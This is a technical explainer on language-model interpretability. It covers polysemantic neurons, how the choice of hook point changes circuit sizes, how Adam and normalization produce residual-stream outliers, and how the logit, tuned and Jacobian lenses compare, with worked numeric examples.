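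### More features than neurons

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) cites such neurons as a main reason researchers came to prefer directions (weighted combinations of neurons) as the units of analysis. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions.

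In an invented example, two neurons represent three features. French text sets the neurons to (1, 0), a contract sets them to (0, 1), and a recipe sets them to (1, 1). Three neurons in a later layer recover the features.

| Text | Neurons (n₁, n₂) | French: ReLU(n₁ − n₂) | Contract: ReLU(n₂ − n₁) | Recipe: ReLU(n₁ + n₂ − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French text | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Contract | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
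| Recipe | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| French contract | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first three rows are correct because ReLU removes the negative values that the overlap causes. In the last row, the later neurons respond to a French contract as if it were a recipe. If French contracts are rare in the training data, this error adds little to the training loss, and the overlap lets the model represent a third feature.

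Both neurons are polysemantic, although the neuron basis is as privileged here as in any other ReLU layer. Rotating the basis does not help, because any basis of a two-dimensional space has only two axes and there are three features. Researchers who want one direction per feature therefore need more directions than dimensions. Many now use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks trained to reconstruct activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

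Researchers at the large laboratories still generally regard neurons as polysemantic. For this reason, Anthropic's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* replaces the MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer with 4,096 learned features. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes most neurons in ordinary networks as performing many distinct functions.

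OpenAI responded by training language models similar to GPT-2 with most of the weights forced to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that the parts of these models responsible for particular tasks often contain neurons that match natural concepts, though making the weights sparser reduces the model's capability. Ordinary and weight-sparse models both apply a nonlinearity to single coordinates, so the nonlinearity cannot by itself determine how many meanings a neuron has.

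### A comparison that depended on the hook point

An influential comparison between neurons and SAE features seemed to favour the features heavily. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) searched a small language model, Pythia-70M, for circuits, which are small sets of units that are enough to produce a given behaviour. The behaviour they studied was agreement between subject and verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars have".

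To test a circuit C, they replaced every unit outside it with its average value over the dataset and measured how much of the model's performance remained:

$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here m measures how much more likely the model makes one verb form than the other, M is the whole model, and ∅ is the model with every unit replaced by its average. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1. Fewer than 100 SAE features explained most of the performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half. Human raters also found the features easier to interpret.

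The feature circuits had one advantage, which was that Marks and colleagues let them include the SAE's error, the part of an activation it fails to reproduce, as a separate unit. They acknowledged that this error cannot be compared fairly with a neuron because it is a whole vector. Leaving out the errors for the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

In a footnote, Marks and colleagues say they use "neuron" for any direction along a stored axis, "not necessarily preceded by a nonlinearity". Their SAEs read the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream, and for the neuron circuits they replaced SAE features with neurons. All three locations use the residual stream's coordinates, so the 1,500 units were not neurons in the narrow sense, and a rotated copy of the same model could have given a different number.

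In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues noticed that earlier work had used MLP outputs as the baseline for learned features. They repeated the subject-verb test on Llama 3.1 8B with several kinds of units, including MLP outputs and the neurons of the hidden layer. For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 sentence pairs to select a circuit and 40 others to test it. Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made of MLP output coordinates.

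If only one neuron is active, with value 3 and writer w, the MLP's output is 3w. That neuron accounts for the whole output, but w generally has nonzero values in all 4,096 coordinates of the stream, so a circuit made of output coordinates may need thousands of them for the same effect. Rotating the stream so that w lies along the first axis would reduce the number of output coordinates needed to one, without changing the number of neurons needed.

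The hook point also affected which layers appeared to contain the important units. Arora and colleagues found the highest-scoring MLP output coordinates concentrated in the last two layers, while the highest-scoring neurons were spread much more evenly across layers. A researcher who recorded only MLP outputs might have concluded that the MLPs process agreement almost entirely in the last two layers.

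Moving the hook point brought neurons almost level with SAE features. To close the remaining gap, Arora and colleagues also had to change how they chose the circuit's units. They first used integrated gradients, which estimates a unit's importance by moving it in ten steps from its value on one sentence of a pair to its value on the other, and averaging the output's sensitivity across the steps. They replaced this with RelP, which holds the RMSNorm divisor, the attention weights and the sigmoid factor in SiLU constant at their values for a given sentence. This makes most of the model linear and takes one pass instead of ten. A gated MLP still multiplies two vectors that both depend on the residual stream, which would count each contribution twice, so RelP halves the contributions there.

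With RelP, circuits of about 200 neurons were nearly perfect and as small as circuits of SAE features. So the hook point explains the factor of 100, and the selection method explains the smaller remaining gap.

This is strong evidence about the hook point, because Arora and colleagues compared neurons with MLP outputs in the same model, on the same sentences and with the same selection method. They also tested Gemma 2 (Google, 2024) with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and neurons again did better than MLP outputs, by a factor of about 100 in the smaller model. The evidence that neurons are as good as SAE features is narrower. It comes mainly from one type of grammatical task, and for Gemma 2 Arora and colleagues more cautiously describe neurons as competitive. All of these models have gated MLPs, while Pythia-70M does not. Arora and colleagues suggest that gating itself may let a model store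 more features while keeping activations sparse, but they did not test this.

### Small circuits and single meanings

Arora and colleagues also looked at what individual neurons do. They asked the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found 257 neurons that strongly influenced the answer. From these they picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, multiplying the neurons' values by a factor between −4 and 4, chosen separately for each group, changed the model's top answer. Weakening the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of a different state.

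One neuron in layer 23 had a consistent effect across a set of 50 such questions. Arora and colleagues could change the top answer from the capital to the state for a majority of the questions by rescaling that neuron alone. Single neurons can therefore have a recognizable role, but the 23 neurons with clear descriptions were selected by hand and make up only 9% of the circuit.

Other neurons in their circuits look polysemantic. A neuron in layer 19 that helps with verb agreement takes negative values on plural subjects in English and, less cleanly, positive values on what seem to be plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. Another, in layer 30, is positive on the English word "it" and negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Arora and colleagues used automatic descriptions that treat each neuron's positive and negative values separately, so a neuron with two clear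 descriptions may still have two meanings.

Small circuits are compatible with superposition because researchers measure a circuit's size on one task at a time, whereas a neuron is polysemantic if it serves several tasks. In the example with three kinds of text, the circuit for recognizing recipes needs only two first-layer neurons, but French text also activates one of them and contracts also activate the other.

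## Why trained residual streams still have special coordinates

Tim Dettmers, who worked on running language models with 8-bit numbers, found that a few coordinates of the residual stream in large transformers took values up to 20 times larger than any other. By the rotation argument, the coordinates should all look much alike, because no nonlinearity acts on them individually.

In 2023, Elhage and colleagues investigated what these large values do for the model and why they line up with the stored coordinates. The alignment is puzzling because a feature that points in a random direction contributes only about 1/√d of its length to each of the stream's d coordinates, or about 1/36 when there are 1,280 coordinates. A very strong feature should therefore make every coordinate somewhat larger instead of making one coordinate huge.

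### The kurtosis test

Elhage and colleagues used a language model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates in its residual stream. Like Dettmers, they counted any value above 6 or below −6 as an outlier. Over 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens each, a typical layer had between 20 and 60 coordinates that produced at least one outlier, and this number grew with depth.

The threshold of 6 is arbitrary, so they looked for a test that does not need one. They chose kurtosis, which should be about 3 in an arbitrary basis for these reasons:

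1. If the basis is arbitrary, each feature points in a random direction.
2. One can generate a random direction by drawing every coordinate independently from the same normal distribution and then rescaling the vector to length one. This works because such draws favour no direction over any other.
3. An activation is a sum of features, each multiplied by its strength, and a sum of independent normal variables is also normal.

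The kurtosis of each token's activation across its 1,280 coordinates, averaged over many tokens, was far above 3. Applying a random rotation to the same activations reduced it to almost exactly 3.

A single outlier can produce this pattern. Suppose 1,279 coordinates are drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the last coordinate is 20. The kurtosis is then about 74. A random rotation spreads the outlier over all the coordinates, which typically changes each by about 0.56, and the kurtosis returns to about 3.

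However, a kurtosis of 3 does not prove that the stored basis is arbitrary, because the coordinates would also look normal if the strengths of the features were normally distributed. Kurtosis also does not measure whether the same coordinate is large every time. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) therefore reports excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) separately from the persistence of the most prominent coordinate (the fraction of layers in which it is the largest outlier), though neither measures what a coordinate means.

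### Ruling out normalization and rounding

Elhage and colleagues trained a model without LayerNorm's two basis-dependent operations, centring and separate gains for each coordinate. It performed as well as the original and its kurtosis was at least as high, which suggests that the special coordinates don't depend on those operations.

Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein suggested rounding as a cause of the special coordinates. Computers usually store activations with 16 or 32 bits, and adding a small number to a large one loses digits. A model might therefore do better if it kept large and small features in separate coordinates. If so, rotating a trained model should damage it, because a rotation mixes the coordinates. But when Elhage and colleagues rotated their modified model, its loss of about 3.02 nats rose by much less than the usual difference in loss between models trained from different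 random starting points.

Rounding could still have mattered during training, so they trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. In the "shared rotation" model, every layer reads the stream through the same rotation and writes to it through the inverse. In the "independent rotations" model, every read and write has its own rotation. Adding independent rotations to a finished model would ruin it, but this model learned its weights with the rotations in place.

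Both models ended up with essentially the same loss as the baseline, but their outliers were in different places:

| Model | Kurtosis in the residual stream | Kurtosis in the basis the layers compute in |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Far above 3 | The same, since the bases coincide |
| Shared rotation | Almost exactly 3 | About as high as in the baseline |
| Independent rotations | Almost exactly 3 | Slightly raised, mainly in early layers |

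The outliers followed the basis of the layers' weights, not that of the stream. They nearly disappeared when the layers had different bases, which suggests that many layers build them up by writing along the same coordinates. The equal losses show that a transformer can train well without a privileged basis in its stream.

### How Adam depends on the basis

This left Adam as the main suspect. Adam is the most widely used optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into changes to the weights. A gradient g states how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. For every weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square, and changes the weight by

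$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\varepsilon}$$

where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Plain gradient descent, usually called SGD (stochastic gradient descent), changes the weight by −ηg.

Adam thus divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's own gradient. This example uses a gradient of (3, 4), a learning rate of 1 and the rotation R from the earlier examples. On the first step, the ratio of m to √v is the sign of each gradient component, because Adam corrects for starting its averages at zero.

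| | Gradient descent | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Step computed in the standard basis | (−3, −4) | (−1, −1) |
| Step computed in the rotated basis | (−5, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| The rotated step, turned back | (−3, −4) | (−0.6, −0.8) |

Gradient descent takes the same step whether or not the basis is rotated, but Adam does not. If the architecture has no preferred directions and the initial weights come from a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction, gradient descent is equally likely to end at any rotated version of a given model. With Adam, some rotated versions can be much more likely than others.

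Elhage and colleagues called their conclusion provisional because they reached it by elimination. They had not trained a model with a different optimizer, and they acknowledged that an unidentified mechanism could be responsible.

### Replacing Adam

Later experiments changed the optimizer. *S2D* (2026), a paper on making networks tolerate low-precision numbers, cites one in which excess kurtosis quickly rose above 100 in models trained with Adam but stayed much lower in models trained with SGD.

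Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *From Attention to Activation*, ran a broader comparison and introduced an optimizer called OrthoAdam. OrthoAdam multiplies each gradient by a fixed random orthogonal matrix, computes Adam's step in that rotated basis, and rotates the step back before changing the weights. It therefore adapts its step sizes along the rotated coordinates instead of the stored ones.

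They also changed the softmax function, which turns a head's attention scores into weights. Ordinary softmax makes the weights sum to one, so a head must assign weight even when no token is relevant, and it usually assigns it to the first token. Their replacement, softmax-1, adds 1 to the denominator, so the weights can sum to almost zero.

The table shows results for GPT-2-style models with 130 million parameters. Kaul and colleagues trained the SGD models for eight times as many steps because SGD learns more slowly.

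| Optimizer | Normalization | Softmax | Perplexity | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | RMSNorm, one gain | softmax-1 | 26.6 | 140.0 |
| RMSProp (adaptive, like Adam) | RMSNorm, one gain | softmax-1 | 27.4 | 70.5 |
| SGD with momentum | RMSNorm, one gain | softmax-1 | 25.3 | 5.0 |
| SGD without momentum | RMSNorm, one gain | softmax-1 | 33.4 | 3.2 |
| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, one gain | softmax-1 | 26.8 | 3.0 |
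| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, a gain per coordinate | softmax-1 | 26.7 | 380.9 |
| OrthoAdam | LayerNorm | softmax-1 | 26.6 | 188.4 |
| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, one gain | ordinary | 27.3 | 323.0 |

The first five rows are good evidence that Adam causes the high kurtosis, because only the optimizer and the length of training differ. OrthoAdam provides the strongest evidence because it matches Adam's perplexity in the same number of steps with a kurtosis of 3. The result also held in a model with 1.4 billion parameters, where switching to both OrthoAdam and softmax-1 reduced the kurtosis at positions after the first token from 351.9 to 3.0, while perplexity went from 13.4 to 13.3.

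The last three rows show that Adam is not the only cause. Elhage and colleagues had ruled out LayerNorm as the cause because outliers persisted without its centring and its separate gain for each coordinate, but they were still using Adam. Kaul and colleagues found that with OrthoAdam, separate gains are enough to bring the outliers back.

Ordinary softmax also brought the outliers back. When Kaul and colleagues trained a Llama-style model with 130 million parameters, OrthoAdam alone left the kurtosis for tokens after the first at 169.5, compared with 170.0 for Adam. It dropped to 6.9 only when they used softmax-1 as well. These results count against their description of outliers and attention to the first token as unrelated.

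### Why the values are large

Softmax can encourage large values along some direction, but it cannot make that direction a stored axis, because it acts on attention scores, which stay the same when the stream rotates. The size of the outliers and their alignment with the coordinates therefore need separate explanations, and Adam mainly explains the alignment.

*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) attributes the size of these coordinates to rescaling. Normalization divides a vector by its root mean square, so a model can use one large coordinate to shrink all the others. For example, RMSNorm turns (3, 4, 0) into (1.04, 1.39, 0), but (3, 4, 12) into (0.40, 0.53, 1.60). When the researchers changed the architecture to give models other ways to rescale, the models had much smaller activations, even though they were still trained with Adam.

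An outlier can therefore be essential to a trained model even if it carries almost no information about the text. *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think* (2026) tests this in models with 1.3 billion parameters by replacing the largest coordinate in the input of each mixer, the part of a block that moves information between tokens, with a constant. In one model, setting the coordinate to zero raised perplexity from 15.66 to 448.70. Fixing it at its average over the tokens, which also removes any information it carried about the text, raised perplexity only to 16.89.

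*S2D* describes the extreme magnitudes as mostly artefacts of optimization rather than functional necessities. This is a reasonable description of what training can avoid, since OrthoAdam models do well without outliers, but it does not mean that one can delete an outlier from a model that already has it.

Residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, may help outliers persist. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2026) compares transformers with and without them. In its simplified model, the d coordinates entering a layer are independent and have excess kurtosis γ. Without a residual connection, a dense orthogonal matrix mixes all the coordinates and reduces the excess kurtosis to the order of γ/d. With one, each input coordinate is also added directly to the output, so the excess kurtosis stays on the order of γ.

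Their experiments with 24-layer language models fit this account. In models with residual connections trained with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, excess kurtosis grew throughout training. KL Shampoo, an optimizer that rescales whole gradient matrices instead of single entries, slowed this growth considerably but did not prevent it. In models without residual connections, trained with KL Shampoo from orthogonal initial weights, excess kurtosis stayed near zero, and in one layer it was 0.259 at the end of training. But these models had slightly lower average accuracy on eight benchmarks, 0.435 compared with 0.449 for the AdamW model.

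Residual connections cannot select the stored axes, because adding two rotated vectors gives the rotated sum. Ji and colleagues' calculation assumes independent coordinates, which already singles out a basis, because heavy-tailed variables that are independent in one basis are generally not independent in another. The calculation is therefore better evidence about how alignment persists from layer to layer than about where it begins. The outliers that remained with KL Shampoo may have come from another basis-dependent part of training, such as separate gains.

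### A rotated model still works

Special coordinates do not refute the rotation proof, though they are easily misread as doing so. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, writes that training "breaks native rotational symmetry". In a post about the same research, Guda goes further, writing that one should be able to rotate the stream together with the weights without changing the function, but that trained models do not work that way.

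Transformers can work without special coordinates in the residual stream, as Elhage and colleagues' rotation test showed on a model that had outliers. High kurtosis means only that training tends to produce some of the many sets of weights that give the same outputs. Engineers rely on different weights giving the same outputs when they rotate a trained model to spread out its outliers before converting it to 4-bit numbers.

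Rotation does not remove the direction in which the residual stream is unusually large. If the outlier lies along coordinate 17 in the original model, it lies along R times that axis in the model rotated by R, and is just as large. The only difference is that the direction no longer lines up with a single coordinate, so it doesn't stand out in a list of coordinates.

### Making coordinates meaningful on purpose

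The outliers are a side effect of training, but researchers can also train a model so that its residual coordinates are easier to interpret. OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by keeping only the largest entries of every weight matrix after each AdamW step and setting the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

This constraint depends on the basis. Rotating the reader (1, 0) gives (0.6, −0.8), which has two nonzero weights instead of one. A limit on the number of nonzero weights therefore favors keeping a concept in one coordinate over spreading it across many. The researchers also chose RMSNorm over LayerNorm so that zero would keep a special meaning in the stream. LayerNorm would turn (0, 0, 0, 8) into a multiple of (−2, −2, −2, 6), which has no zeros.

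One of their models had to predict whether a list in Python code should end with one closing bracket or two. The embedding of an opening bracket writes to residual coordinates 759, 826 and 1711. An attention head in layer 2 averages this signal over the preceding text and writes the result to coordinate 1249, whose value represents how deeply the list is nested. A head in layer 4 compares this value with a threshold and writes to coordinate 1079 if the list is nested.

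This reading predicts that a very long list should dilute the signal, because the head takes an average, and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model did make this mistake, and its errors tracked the value of coordinate 1249. This is much better evidence for a coordinate's meaning than high kurtosis, which would be similar if the coordinate only rescaled the others.

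Across 20 simple coding tasks, the circuits in weight-sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same pretraining loss. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually, far more than in an ordinary model. But some concepts were still spread over several coordinates that also had other functions. Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, so the method is unlikely to produce a competitive model.

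These models are also an exception to the rule that one can rotate the stream freely. The researchers added a function that keeps the largest quarter of the values each layer reads from or writes to the stream and sets the rest to zero. Like ReLU, this function acts on the stored coordinates, so rotating the stream would generally change the output.

### Privilege by architecture, by optimizer and by function

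A basis or direction can be privileged for different reasons, and a researcher can draw different conclusions in each case.

If the architecture privileges a basis, as it does for neurons, researchers have good reason even before seeing any data to record activations in that basis and treat its coordinates as separate parts of the computation, though each coordinate may still have several meanings.

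If the optimizer privileges a basis, researchers can expect unusual statistics along the stored axes and should check them for outliers. A large value reflects how the model was trained more than it reflects the text. Kaul and colleagues observed that the same coordinates are large whatever the input, and suspected that they don't represent any feature of it. A few outliers are even weaker evidence of what the other coordinates mean. In the model Elhage and colleagues studied, over 95% of the coordinates in a typical layer never produced an outlier.

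A direction can also be privileged by its effect on what the model does. Guda proposes using the unembedding row of the token the model is about to predict as the reference direction. If the model predicts "Paris", this is the row for "Paris", and it may change with the next prediction. The direction does not depend on the stored axes, since rotating the stream rotates the unembedding with it.

Guda divides each activation into four perpendicular parts. P is the part along the predicted token's direction. D contains the few remaining directions along which activations vary most between prompts, S contains the next few, and F contains everything else. Guda applied this to 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. On questions with one-word answers, D had an effective dimension of about 4 in the ten instruction-tuned models. This dimension had no clear relation to the width of the residual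 stream, which ranged from 2,880 to 8,192. On open-ended prompts, D's effective dimension averaged 13.6.

To test what these parts do, Guda scrambled one at a time by applying a fixed random rotation within it, about 70% of the way through the network, at every step of text generation. Scrambling D changed the first generated token for 64% of prompts. On average, the text first differed from the original after about 1 token when Guda scrambled D, about 6 for S, and about 23 for a random set of 12 directions. Scrambling D also changed the kind of response in 42.3% of cases, for example from a story to a question about the task, compared with 8.8% for S.

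These experiments show that the directions in D have a large and early effect on the output, whatever the basis. They are weaker evidence that the predicted token's direction organizes the stream. Guda selected D for its high variance, so scrambling it is expected to have a large effect. Removing a single direction also hardly changes which others vary most, unless the removed direction was itself among the most variable, and Guda found that it was not.

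Guda reports average angles of about 84 to 87 degrees between the predicted token's direction and the main directions of variation. These angles are close to what chance would produce, though Guda treats the separation as a finding in itself. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically lies about 89 degrees from any one axis and about 87 degrees from the space spanned by twelve of them.

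A measure of how tightly activations cluster provides a better argument for the reference direction. Clustering weakens from D to S to F, and this change is steeper than in an ordinary ranking by variance, which recovers only 46% of it for the most varied prompts. However, the ordinary ranking has no reference direction, so the comparison does not show that the predicted token's direction is better than any other token's. Guda acknowledges this limitation and suggests repeating the analysis with other tokens.

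## How the layer and hook point change what is read

A change of basis can't make up for recording at the wrong place, as the records of Ines and Tom showed. The wrong place is also hard to identify, because every hook point gives correct numbers about some part of the computation.

### One fact at each hook point

After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should predict "are", not "is". It makes this prediction at "cabinet", so the information that the subject is plural has to get there from "keys". Suppose one attention head moves it and a neuron in the same block responds by raising the score of "are". The table shows how this information moves through the block. All rows except the second refer to the token "cabinet".

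| Hook point | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Stream entering the block | Whether the fact has already arrived | Which earlier layer wrote it |
| The head's value vector at "keys" | What the head has to offer from that token | Whether a later token takes it |
| Attention weights | How much "cabinet" takes from "keys" | What it takes |
| Output of the attention layer | What this block brings in from other tokens | What the stream already held |
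| Stream between the two layers | Everything available to the MLP | Whether the MLP uses it |
| Neurons | Which neurons respond | Where in the stream they write |
| Output of the MLP | What the block adds in response | Which neurons added it |
| Stream leaving the block | What later layers receive | Where it came from |

A probe for plural subjects would fail on the stream entering the block at "cabinet" and succeed on the same stream at "keys". A report that the model "does not know the number of the subject at layer 10" is therefore incomplete without the token position. Switching between neurons and MLP outputs was enough to change the size of Arora and colleagues' circuits by a factor of 100.

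### A write that a later layer cancels

Each layer (here, a whole block) adds its output to the residual stream, so a later layer can remove what an earlier one wrote by adding its negative. For example, layer 5 could write v = (4, 0) and layer 7 could write −v.

| Layer | What it writes | Stream after it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | (0, 1) | (0, 3) |
| 5 | (4, 0) | (4, 3) |
| 6 | (0, 1) | (4, 4) |
| 7 | (−4, 0) | (0, 4) |
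| 8 | (0, 2) | (0, 6) |

The stream contains v after layer 6 but not after layer 8. The layer outputs show both the write of v and the write of −v, but one has to add them to see that they cancel. Someone who looked only at the output of layer 7 might report that the model represents the opposite of v, although −v is never in the stream.

Although no trace of v appears after layer 8, v may still have had an effect. Layer 6 could have used v to compute its own output, (0, 1), and an attention head could have copied v to a later token before layer 7 removed it. The records also don't show why layer 7 writes −v. A researcher could find out by deleting layer 5's write and running the rest of the model. If layer 7 writes −v in response to v, the first coordinate will stay at 0. If it writes −v regardless, the first coordinate will end at −4.

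Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, found large-scale cancellation between MLPs and attention layers in small transformers trained with an added penalty that pushed the state after every layer toward the final prediction. On average across the six usable models, the MLPs together added 9,103 to the predicted token's score and the attention layers subtracted 8,113. Measuring the MLPs alone would miss that attention cancels about nine tenths of their contribution. In models trained without the penalty, the MLPs added only 255. The penalty is unusual, so these results are evidence that cancellation this large can occur in a working model, but not that it occurs in ordinary ones.

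### The logit lens and the tuned lens

Many researchers read the stream by translating it into vocabulary tokens. The simplest method is the logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It takes the stream h after some intermediate layer and treats it as if it were the stream after the last one:

$$\text{logit lens}(h) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{Norm}(h))$$

Here Norm is the model's final normalization, W_U is the unembedding, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing to the residual stream.

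People usually want the lens to show what the model has computed so far. This requires assuming that all layers share the output's coordinates, so that a direction that stands for "Paris" at the unembedding also stands for "Paris" in the middle of the network. The rotation argument does not justify this assumption, because a model that stores the whole stream in one basis can still use different directions in that basis for the same content at different depths. Rotating the stream would not expose the problem either, since the lens's output is invariant to rotation.

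Suppose the unembedding row for "Paris" is (1, 0), and the residual stream after layer 5 is (0, 3), where the second coordinate holds the evidence for Paris. A later layer copies the second coordinate into the first, so the final stream is (3, 3). Without normalization, "Paris" gets a final score of 3, but the logit lens at layer 5 gives it 0.

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a learned matrix A and a learned constant vector b for each layer:

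$$\text{tuned lens}(h) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{Norm}(A\,h + b))$$

Training adjusts A and b to make the result match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. In the example, training could set A to copy the second coordinate into the first, and the lens would then give "Paris" a score of 3.

This replaces the assumption of shared coordinates with the assumption that one matrix and one constant per layer can translate the layer's coordinates into the output's, whatever the input. It also assumes that a good translation agrees with the final prediction, which is a problem when the stream contains an intermediate result. If a model must identify Mars before answering "red", a map that turns the representation of Mars into "red" fits the training target better than one that turns it into "Mars".

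*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports this in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a prompt with these two steps, the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the network's depth onward, while the logit lens gave "Mars" and then "red" in the upper layers. In roughly the first third of the network, the matrix A had almost no effect, and the tuned lens's better predictions came from the constant b. Since b is the same for every input, this improvement used no information from the text.

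### When the answer reaches the output directions

If the logit lens doesn't show the answer in an early layer, the answer may be there in other coordinates, or the model may not have computed it yet. Oskin tried to distinguish these cases in transformers of the same size and general design as GPT-2 small, with 12 layers and 125 million parameters. Nine training runs differed only in their random starting points, and Oskin analysed the five that produced a usable model.

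Oskin applied the logit lens to each layer's output alone and measured the angle between the resulting scores and the model's final scores. An angle of 0 degrees means that the output favours the same tokens as the final prediction, in the same proportions. For attention layers, the angle was between 75 and 96 degrees at every depth. For MLPs, it was about 85 degrees through most of the network, then fell to about 55 degrees over the last four layers. When Oskin applied the lens to the whole residual stream, the final answer became the top-scoring token and stayed there from layer 9.2 on average. At 39% of token positions, this happened only after the last layer.

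The angles do not establish Oskin's claim that the early writes lie in a subspace that the unembedding discards, because a write can raise the scores of many other tokens and still be at 90 degrees to the final scores. Oskin's own breakdown of the scores includes writes that each promote other tokens and largely cancel by the end. As with the angles Guda reports, chance alone would also produce angles close to 90 degrees, so these angles are weak evidence that training keeps the writes away from the output directions.

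A rotation experiment gives better evidence that the position matters:

1. Turn the value vectors of every attention head in a trained model by 10 degrees toward the output directions, let attention average them across tokens as usual, and measure how much the model's loss rises.
2. Do the same with random rotations of equal size.
3. Repeat both without the averaging, so that each token keeps its own rotated value.

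With averaging, rotating the values toward the output directions did 64 times as much damage as a random rotation, and 84 times as much at 20 degrees. Without averaging, it did 1.05 and 1.14 times as much. Oskin concludes that attention works away from the output directions because averaging there would mix the predictions of different tokens.

The control without averaging makes this a convincing result about what harms a finished model. The factors are large partly because a small random rotation does little. At 40 degrees, where the random rotation also hurts, the factor is 16. The result does not establish why training puts the values there, and Oskin calls the explanation an inference. MLPs do not average across tokens, yet between layers 1 and 7 they write just as far from the final scores as attention does. Oskin explains this by saying that MLPs have to work where attention has left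 its results, but the experiment did not test that.

Oskin also asked whether the late layers rotate existing content toward the output or write something new. Between layers 8 and 11, the best-fitting rotation accounted for 38% of the change, and the stream grew 1.74 times longer, which a rotation cannot do. The last few MLPs wrote nearly all of the answer. So when the logit lens doesn't show the answer at layer 5 in these models, it is often because no layer has yet written it along the output directions. The stream does already hold material that the late MLPs will use to compute the answer.

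### Directions chosen by what they make the model say

Gurnee and colleagues also read the stream as vocabulary tokens, but they choose each token's direction by its effect on the model's later output. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, starts from a question about small changes. If one nudges the stream at layer ℓ and token t, how does the final stream change at t and at every later token t′? The answer is a matrix of derivatives called a Jacobian, which they average over token positions and 1,000 text samples:

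$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}} \qquad\qquad \text{J-lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{Norm}(J_\ell\,h_\ell))$$

In the Paris example, raising the first coordinate by 1 raises the final first coordinate by 1, and raising the second coordinate raises both final coordinates by 1. So

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

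and "Paris" gets its score of 3. Unlike the tuned lens, this matrix comes from what the later layers do to the stream, and nobody has trained it to agree with the prediction. The logit lens is the special case in which J is the identity matrix.

The averaging is meant to separate a general tendency to say a word from the use that one particular text makes of it. The method also requires choosing a layer near the output at which to measure the effect. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues by default measured it on the residual stream before the last block, because including that block sometimes added noise to the readout.

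On the Mars prompt, the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red", but below 58% of the network's depth it gave only word fragments. The gap was wider when the model read a protein sequence or a face drawn in text characters. On those inputs, the J-lens gave a series of relevant concepts, while the logit lens gave mostly noise.

Which lens is most accurate depends on whether one wants to read the model's intermediate steps or predict its output. Gurnee and colleagues collected six sets of prompts on which the model should compute a known concept that is in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens recovered these concepts best on all six, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two, and the tuned lens came last. On the multi-step questions, removing a concept's J-lens direction also changed the output about twice as much as removing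 its logit-lens or tuned-lens direction. However, the tuned lens is the best of the three at predicting the model's next token, and the J-lens is the worst through most of the network.

Gurnee and colleagues also report a case where the J-lens doesn't show information that the model clearly has. They gave the model a passage whose next word had to be an adjective, and asked for either the next word or its part of speech. The model used the grammatical fact in both cases, supplying an adjective when asked for the next word. But "adjective" was among the lens's ten highest tokens only when they asked for the part of speech, and then at three positions in the passage.

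An empty readout doesn't show that nothing is there, unless there is a separate reason to think the readout would have shown it. The J-lens has one direction per vocabulary token, so it can miss a concept that takes several tokens to name. It also favours content the model is likely to put into words, and a few J-lens directions never accounted for more than 10% of an activation's variance. A probe trained on labelled examples might find what the J-lens misses, if the researcher already knows what to look for.

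A full readout also needs care, because the training objective can change what it shows. Training with Oskin's penalty brought the middle of the network within about 13 degrees of the final scores, with nearly normal benchmark results. The logit lens would show much more of the prediction in the middle of such a model than in one trained without the penalty.

### Content that moves to another direction

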